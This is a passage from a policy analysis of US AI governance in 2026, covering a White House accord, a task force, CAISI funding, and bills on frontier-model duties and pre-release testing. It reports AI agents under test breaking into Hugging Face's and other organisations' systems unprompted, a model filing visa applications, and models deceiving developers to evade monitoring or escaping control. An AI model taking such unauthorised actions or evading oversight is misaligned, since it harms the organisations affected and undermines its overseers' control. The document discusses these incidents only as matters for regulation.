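By then a different danger had drawn attention. In July a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. An unreleased model was partly responsible. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Executive Order 14409 did little to address this danger, because it deals with what people might do with a model after they obtain it, whereas these models had acted without instructions while their developers were testing them.

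On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined Biden's similar pledges in 2023, were not among the signatories. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

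1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They also have to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and oversees the whole arrangement.

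The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks again, and a committee of directors reads the reports. Each layer exists partly because the one below it might make mistakes or hide them. But outside accountants follow standards they did not write with their clients, and the law punishes false accounts, while the Accord's signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards" themselves. None of the Accord's four layers involves a government test, so a company could keep every promise in it without ever showing CAISI a model.

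Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding", and notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The document signalled "no government regulation for now", in the words of NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The signatories said it may make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law.

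Self-regulation also carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree on standards may be accused of conspiring to restrict competition. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that follows a standard set by law is safer, because it has not agreed with its rivals to hold back.

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies and the White House announced some dates. CNA (2026) quoted its statement:

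- By 31 December 2026, the companies form their internal teams and hire external auditors. They also announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "aim" to hold the board meetings. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so auditors may start by helping to decide what they will later check. Even so, anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, while the public has no comparable way to check the testing framework.

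### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance is a member. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, takes part from outside government.

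The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the Accord's dates. The Force also commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

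The report, which goes to Trump and Wiles, will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to the Hindustan Times. Under the charter, the Force must reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The administration has therefore not ruled out every new duty. Reporting an incident is a much smaller burden than waiting for permission to release a model, so someone who favours light regulation could support a reporting requirement while opposing mandatory approval.

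The Force made demands without waiting for a law. Gold (2026), citing a State Department spokesman in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. By 16 October the Force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Democrats in Congress replied that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the plan lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

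### Why wait before writing rules

The White House says in the first section of the June order that America leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The timing fits this causal claim poorly. The AI Action Plan already described American developers as the leaders in July 2025, six months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so they must have built much of that lead while Biden's reporting duty was in force. However, reporting test results is a small burden, so this history is weak evidence about what a heavier rule would do.

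A better argument for voluntary testing is that it can adapt faster than a statute. To write a rule, lawmakers have to say in advance which models are dangerous and what the danger is. If they pick a threshold of 10^26 operations and developers later learn to build dangerous models with less, the rule will burden developers of large, harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones. Amending a statute can take years. A president can change an executive order in a day, and a company can change its practices even faster.

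The events of 2026 give this argument some support. In June the administration was worried about people using models to hack, and by August it also had to worry about models hacking without being told to. A law passed in June might have fixed the rules around the first concern. Instead, the administration had the Accord by the end of September and federal guidance two and a half weeks later.

That guidance, the ten voluntary practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA, introduces a definition of a "control incident". National Law Review explains that the term covers cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. The AI system causes the incident, whereas a computer system is the victim of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page, the agencies do not count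 its behaviour as a control incident, because someone told it what to do. The agencies would have found it hard to draft that definition before anyone had seen such incidents.

The Biden order is a counterexample. In 2023 it listed automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a dangerous capability, and Mythos demonstrated that capability two and a half years later. People writing early rules can therefore guess right, but two cases are too few to show how often they do. A law might also avoid the problem by creating an evaluator and letting it update the thresholds, as supporters of a light federal statute propose.

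### What existing law can reach

Supporters of light regulation say that general laws against fraud, hacking and negligence already apply to AI, and that government should punish harm when it occurs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that he favours regulating AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk. Under that approach, medical regulators would deal with AI in medicine and financial regulators with AI in banking, and no agency would license AI models themselves.

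The main example is the FTC inquiry that Ferguson has opened into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The FTC can do this under existing law, but CAISI cannot.

The FTC's power comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The ban could give the Accord some legal force, even though its promises are voluntary. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models when no such auditor exists, the FTC could argue that the company has deceived its customers.

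In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

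The argument is weaker for the incidents that prompted the Accord. Computer crime laws generally punish people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. When an AI agent does this without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. Victims could sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and the field has few settled standards. The administration evidently sees the difficulty, since one of the Force's tasks is to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

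Existing law also acts mostly after harm has occurred. That is often good enough for faulty products, because the threat of a large payment makes companies careful. It works less well when the harm exceeds the company's assets, since no court can collect the difference. Courts can decide whether current law covers a given incident, but whether the threat of liability makes developers careful enough is an empirical question, and most of the relevant cases have not yet reached judgment.

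### Cooperation as a source of information

Light-touch advocates also argue that the government learns more from companies that want to help. A law can require a developer to hand over a model and a list of documents, but it can't as easily make the developer's engineers explain an odd result, suggest a better test or mention a problem that nobody asked about. A company facing a legal demand will have its lawyers read it narrowly, particularly if the answers might lead to a penalty.

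CAISI's experience fits this account. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced, and OpenAI's joint work with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent found two flaws that neither had known about. The October incident practices drew on CAISI's secure tests of frontier models and on feedback from a group within a NIST consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

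Clayton also expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and he points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve deal with risk. Those agencies talk constantly with the firms they oversee. But the Federal Reserve's examiners can inspect a bank's books without the bank's consent, and the bank knows this when it decides how frank to be. His comparison fits cooperation backed by legal power at least as well as cooperation without it.

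A voluntary scheme also has a selection problem. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and says participants may face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. Such questions give companies with something to hide more reason to stay away than companies with good answers. The scheme could therefore collect almost no information about careless developers, even if careful ones provide a great deal.

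Both sides are making empirical claims, and the fair way to test them is to compare what the same developers reveal with and without a legal duty. Biden's reporting rule might have allowed this comparison, but the rule lasted less than fifteen months. The record of which companies have accepted tests is somewhat better evidence, though it shows who took part more clearly than how candid they were.

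### Small companies and the "moat"

Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". A required review that costs $10 million would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% from one with $50 million. The larger company may therefore welcome the rule because it hurts smaller rivals much more.

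Vance made the same point in his Paris speech of February 2025, when he urged governments to ask who benefits when a dominant company requests a safety rule. Sacks went further that October and accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. But a company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good, because a rule that protects a large developer from competition might also protect the public from a dangerous model.

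The harm a testing mandate would do to small companies depends on which companies it covers. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold would not require them to test. It could harm the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Economists could estimate the effect on them from the cost of a test and the number of companies close to the threshold.

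The voluntary scheme has a similar problem. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that smaller developers worry it will entrench the leading companies. A start-up can at least read a published law, but it cannot prepare for a threshold that officials have shown only to its competitors. It may also lose customers to companies whose models the government has reviewed.

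### The race with China

The White House's last main argument is that American developers lead their Chinese competitors by months, and each week a finished model waits for approval gives those competitors time to catch up. In the June order the administration promised to have "the best and most secure technology" deployed rapidly against threats to the country. A slow test would keep a new model from American defenders as well as from attackers.

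CAISI estimated that in July 2026 GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as an American model four months older, and as capable overall as one six months older. A required test that delayed release by a full 30 days would use up a quarter of a four-month lead.

That figure is an upper estimate, because a delay in release need not delay research. While officials test Kestrel, its developer can continue training the next model and use what it learned from Kestrel. The harm is greater if the company cannot use Kestrel internally during the review. Many developers now rely on their newest models to write code and run experiments, so the voluntary framework's reported limits on employee access could slow research more than the delay in sales would. The length of delays and their effect on the lead can both be measured, at least in principle.

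China can also be an argument for testing, because testing under the Action Plan was meant to give early warning. The administration argues that voluntary testing provides this warning without the delay, but that holds only as long as the leading developers keep taking part.

### An objection from the same side

Some supporters of light regulation dislike the administration's scheme. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer, a technology scholar at R Street, a free-market research institute, calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", although the text of the order rules out licensing. Thierer said the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

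The complaint makes sense given the government's other powers. A company that declines a test still wants federal contracts. It has also seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute, and the government later make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Such a company can feel that refusing would be unwise even if nobody threatens it. If developers believe they cannot refuse, the scheme has much of the effect of a mandate without the protections that usually come with one, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal.

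Nolan also quotes a similar complaint from the opposite side of the debate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Publishing everything except the classified benchmark would answer part of both criticisms without requiring anyone to submit a model.

### Who has to prove the danger

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement over most of these arguments, but a government still has to decide what to do while that evidence is missing. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which puts the burden of proof on those who want a rule. Supporters of required testing would put it on the developer, as drug law does.

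The choice depends partly on which mistakes are easier to undo. Light-touch advocates point out that a bad regulation tends to survive, because agencies and companies adapt to it and nobody can count the useful products that never appeared. But a developer cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights, and the harm done when a hospital loses its computers for a week cannot be reversed. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about which of these errors a government should be more willing to risk.

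## The case for a permanent federal evaluator under a light statute

Supporters of a permanent federal evaluator argue that the government can pay people to measure AI risks before it knows which ones justify a rule. They accept much of the case against heavy regulation and would normally let developers decide whether to release their models. But they want Congress to give CAISI a lasting mandate and more money, and to require developers to disclose the risks they find.

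Proponents argue that limited rules and a strong evaluator complement each other. The fewer rules restrain developers in advance, the more the country depends on someone noticing problems early. A developer also has less reason to hide an awkward result from an office that cannot block its product.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, is the idea's main advocate in Congress. His name is on three texts from the summer of 2026: a bill about CAISI alone, a long discussion draft on many areas of AI policy, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the duties of frontier developers. He wrote the draft and the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

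### What a permanent evaluator would add

Obernolte argues that existing regulators need the evaluator even if AI developers face no new rules. The White House's preferred sector-by-sector approach relies on agencies that mostly could not build their own testing laboratories. CAISI's evaluations would give them what he calls "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

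A common evaluator also makes companies' results comparable. Each developer chooses its own tests and settings, so a buyer or a senator who reads two companies' reports may be comparing different things. CAISI avoids that problem by using common tests, as its check of Z.ai's coding claims showed.

Some of the knowledge needed to test models is secret. A company can check whether its model answers questions about nerve agents, but it may not know which missing step has held back a foreign weapons programme. Specialists in the national laboratories and intelligence agencies may know, and can judge whether a model's answer supplies it. The June executive order applies this kind of knowledge only to hacking. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, argues that when the government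 decides which models to cover, it should also consider their chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and their ability to speed up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that a company never plans to release, because companies use their most capable models internally first, often for months.

Obernolte's other main argument is continuity. He told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". CAISI survived the change from Biden to Trump, but the new administration changed its name and mission, and the center has since lost its permanent director. Instability harms this work because measurements are more useful when evaluators repeat them. To learn whether models are becoming better at attacking networks, someone has to keep the old tests and scores, and the people who understand them.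 Staff with the right skills and a security clearance also take a long time to replace. O'Brien warns that government hiring runs "at the speed of bureaucracy", and he proposes a reserve of experts who already hold clearances.

Finally, a permanent evaluator could supply the evidence for later rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. The blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress imposes these requirements before anyone develops the methods, companies can formally comply by running tests that measure little.

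Even if CAISI were permanent, a commerce secretary could still keep test results private, as happened with the tests of DeepSeek-R1, unless the statute required publication. A permanent office could also remain weak, which might be worse than leaving it temporary if Congress then considered the problem solved.

Opponents of regulation worry that an office that measures danger every month will keep producing reasons to regulate, and that a test meant to provide information could become a requirement for selling a model. Supporters would answer that rules based on measurements are likely to be narrower than rules Congress writes in a hurry after a disaster. This assumes legislators will also accept measurements that show a risk is small.

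### The British comparison

Britain already has something close to this arrangement. Its AI Security Institute, like CAISI, cannot legally compel developers to hand over models and relies on their agreement. AP's estimate that CAISI has one-eighth of the British institute's budget implies that the British institute spends about $80 million a year.

CAISI is short of both money and power. Britain has given its own institute enough money but no compulsory powers, and that institute can still do demanding work, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI. An evaluator therefore does not need compulsory powers to build good tests and hire people who can run them. But a larger budget would not help either institute if a developer refused to give it access.

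The British case is a weaker guide to how companies would treat a well-funded American office, because most of the leading Western developers are American and the US government can hurt them in ways that the British government cannot. They might therefore be more cautious with CAISI, or more eager to please it. CAISI also has closer access to America's nuclear and intelligence specialists, an advantage that a larger British budget cannot buy.

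### H.R. 9363: a bill for CAISI alone

The simplest of the three texts is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. Its stated purpose is to establish a centre to keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later.

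The bill would write the office into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the office's present budget and about a quarter of its British counterpart's. Congress would still decide each year how much CAISI received, because an authorisation only permits spending.

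Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want a dispute over the amount to endanger the bill. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

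Obernolte gained a better argument for the money a month later, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing the next day, he said the incident showed the urgency of CAISI's mission. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the office could use more resources. He said government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry, and suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty". Earlier in the year Kratsios had put more emphasis on CAISI's work on standards. The White House and Obernolte both want a permanent office, but they may differ somewhat on what it should do.

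The bill would apparently leave testing voluntary. Roll Call describes its funding, its hiring rules and the new name, but mentions no duty on developers to submit models. A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) postpones the question of CAISI's powers by providing for a study, which the commerce secretary could decide not to conduct. The study would consider whether CAISI should move within the Commerce Department or become a separate agency, and would have to recommend any "additional authority the Center should have".

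### The draft of 4 June

Two weeks before introducing the CAISI bill, Obernolte and Trahan published a far broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The 269-page text also covered cybersecurity, research, and the effects of AI on workers.

The draft combined funding for CAISI with binding duties for companies. It authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and asked the office to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue, would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It would also have had to bring in a licensed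 independent auditor every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The draft lost much of its Democratic support because of that clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as quoted in Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO objected to the clause, while two technology trade groups supported the draft.

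Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into smaller bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This made each part easier to pass, but it also meant Congress could break the bargain by funding the evaluator without imposing the duties, or the reverse.

### H.R. 9925: the FRONTIER Act

The duties went into H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including the computing it used for later fine-tuning. Duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

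- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or at its release, with the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own risk plan. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a risk-management plan and follow it, register with the government, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it keeps to the plan. Normally every three months, it must send officials a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models.
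- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which judges at least every six months whether the company's precautions are good enough.

A company can comply perfectly with a bad plan, so the largest developers face a check on the quality of their plans as well as on their compliance.

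The bill's definitions are fairly precise. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have counted as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term.

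Suppose the company that built Kestrel, the hypothetical model from the previous section, has earned $300 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI. Under the bill, it is a large frontier developer, so it must publish its risk plan, report on its tests of Kestrel by the day Kestrel goes on sale, and pay for an audit each year. If it learns that Kestrel has broken out of its test environment, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The bill never requires it to give Kestrel to CAISI. It assigns its powers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and provides no money for government testing.

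Section 8 is much more restrictive. It would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new written finding. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

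This still differs from licensing because a developer may release a model unless the secretary finds an emergency. A company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could challenge a final order in court. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would partly answer Thierer's fear of a hidden licensing regime, although officials could still act against a company on other grounds.

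The emergency power also strengthens the case for an evaluator. After a company requests a hearing, the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A department without its own testers would have to rely on evidence from the private verifiers and the company whose product it had just suspended. A well-funded CAISI could supply evidence, but the money is in H.R. 9363.

Another weakness of the bill is that the under secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but may not lower it. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

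| | H.R. 9363 | Draft of 4 June | H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | CAISI | Many areas of AI policy | Frontier developers' duties |
| Money for CAISI | $20 million a year | $100 million a year | None |
| Who has duties | No developer duties reported | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | All developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers |
| State laws displaced | None reported | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on three subjects, with no end date |
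| Position in early December 2026 | Approved in committee | Divided into smaller bills | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

### Preemption, the price of the bargain

For AI companies, the main attraction of a federal statute is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. They would accept audits and incident reports in return for a single set of rules. Preemption is also the most common reason such bills have failed.

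Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws without offering federal rules in return. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then tried to act without Congress, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so he had to use lawsuits and funding. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

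Obernolte and Trahan offered states more than the moratorium had. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas the Act regulates: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children's safety, how people and businesses use AI, and state purchases of AI. State attorneys general could ask for companies' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft did, but it would not expire.

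The provision's reach is somewhat unclear. The word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The part on incidents also refers to any "AI model", whereas the Act's reporting duty applies only above 10^26 operations. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from a smaller developer that has no federal duty to report.

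On 19 November Trahan announced a different approach called floor preemption, in which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Suppose federal law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, one state gives them 15 days and another gives them 24 hours. Section 9(b) would remove both state deadlines and leave 72 hours everywhere. Under floor preemption, the 24-hour rule would stay in force, and a company operating nationwide would probably follow it everywhere. Trahan's version is therefore safer for states and much less valuable to industry.

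In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues for uniform AI rules. He warns that states may define AI products differently and that some laws make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do so. He says small businesses suffer most and may leave states where compliance is too hard. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

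Those arguments support a broad moratorium better than they do section 9(b). The association's figure rests on its own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which it counted 131 enacted in 2025. Trahan's summary names three state laws as examples of what the FRONTIER Act would displace, and those three probably conflict little, since the June draft's rules for developers appear to draw on them. The bill would also leave state rules on children's safety in place, so many of the age-verification conflicts would remain. Industry has a stronger argument about the future, because many more states could pass laws that differ from these three and from each other.

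Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will pass one modest law and then leave it unchanged for years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year limit, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which has no time limit.

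A compromise might start from Fiefia's view that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That is close to the division in section 9, but section 9(b) would probably displace much of a Utah bill he plans to reintroduce, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle direct conflicts in the ordinary way. Companies would get something close to a single national rule, but it would be a strict one.

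### After the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they can decide which AI bills receive hearings and votes in both chambers, but they cannot easily pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member voted.

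The results weaken the version of the bargain that industry wanted. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. She would adopt floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. These changes should win over Democrats who disliked the June draft, but they remove much of what Republicans and companies were getting in return, and Trahan will still need some Republican votes.

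Democrats also won full control of six more state governments. If those states pass AI laws, companies will want a national standard more but have less power to dictate its terms. Some might accept a federal law demanding enough that states would have little reason to go further, while others might prefer to wait for a friendlier Congress.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December, during the lame-duck session after the election. As of early December, the House does not appear to have voted on either the FRONTIER Act or the CAISI bill. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. At the 1 December panel with Schruers and Fiefia, Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one either.

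H.R. 9363 has better prospects than a comprehensive law. It passed its committee unanimously, Kratsios has endorsed the idea of putting CAISI into law, and the bill avoids the dispute over state powers. The main open question is funding, and the committee's leaders from both parties already agree that $20 million is too little.

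## The case for required testing before release

With more money, CAISI could test more models, but a developer could still refuse to hand over an unreleased one. Supporters of required testing want Congress to take away that choice. If a test finds a problem, some would hold the model back until the developer fixes it, while others would only make sure that officials learn of the problem before the public gets the model.

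### Why supporters do not want to rely on consent

The main advocate of required testing in the House is Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's AI commission and is the senior Democrat on the intelligence subcommittee for the NSA. When Trump signed the June executive order, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He wrote in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) that sharing dangerous models with the government before release "shouldn't be optional", though the process "can't be bureaucratic".

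The economic argument for a mandate is that a developer keeps the profit from an early release but bears only part of the damage if the model does harm. Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage, mostly to people who never bought it. Its developer is worth $5 billion. A month of testing would cost the company $20 million and halve the risk.

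- For the country, the expected damage is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. Halving it saves $50 million on average, which is well above the cost of the test.
- The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million. Halving that saves it $2.5 million, an eighth of what the test costs.

A company that considered only its own finances would skip the test. These numbers are invented, and real developers have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and their staff's views. But the gap exists whenever a model could do more damage than its developer could pay for. Congress could narrow it by requiring developers to carry insurance, though insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

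Gottheimer accepts that Anthropic acted responsibly with Mythos, but he worries about the next company. "There are bad actors out there," he wrote. A voluntary scheme tends to miss careless developers, and a single untested model could be enough for a disaster. Testing other companies' models would still help somewhat, because officials could estimate what the untested model can do, but they would not learn whether its safeguards work.

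Competition can also push a careful developer to act carelessly, because it may lose customers if it waits a month and its rivals do not. An agreement to wait together would carry the antitrust risk described earlier. Amodei has said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" before companies could safely discuss slowing down, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. A legal duty to test would hold all developers back equally.

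The last argument for required testing is that officials need the power to act on what a test finds. In the earlier example, officials who learned on 20 April that Kestrel could shut down a power grid could only ask for a delay. For hacking, a warning alone is still useful because it lets defenders repair their software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. Supporters of a mandate therefore go too far when they conclude, as they sometimes do, that a finding without power to act on it protects no one. Their claim is closer to the truth for biology, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days. Yet the June order's benchmark covers only hacking, so the official scheme offers least on biology, where power over release would matter most. The danger in biology is not purely theoretical. In September, according to CBS News, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several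 potential efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced his bill on 18 September 2026. He said it was meant to make sure the country could "win the race the right way", not to stop AI (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

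According to MeriTalk, the proposal would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. NSA reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days and could extend the review once, by another 30 days.

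The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

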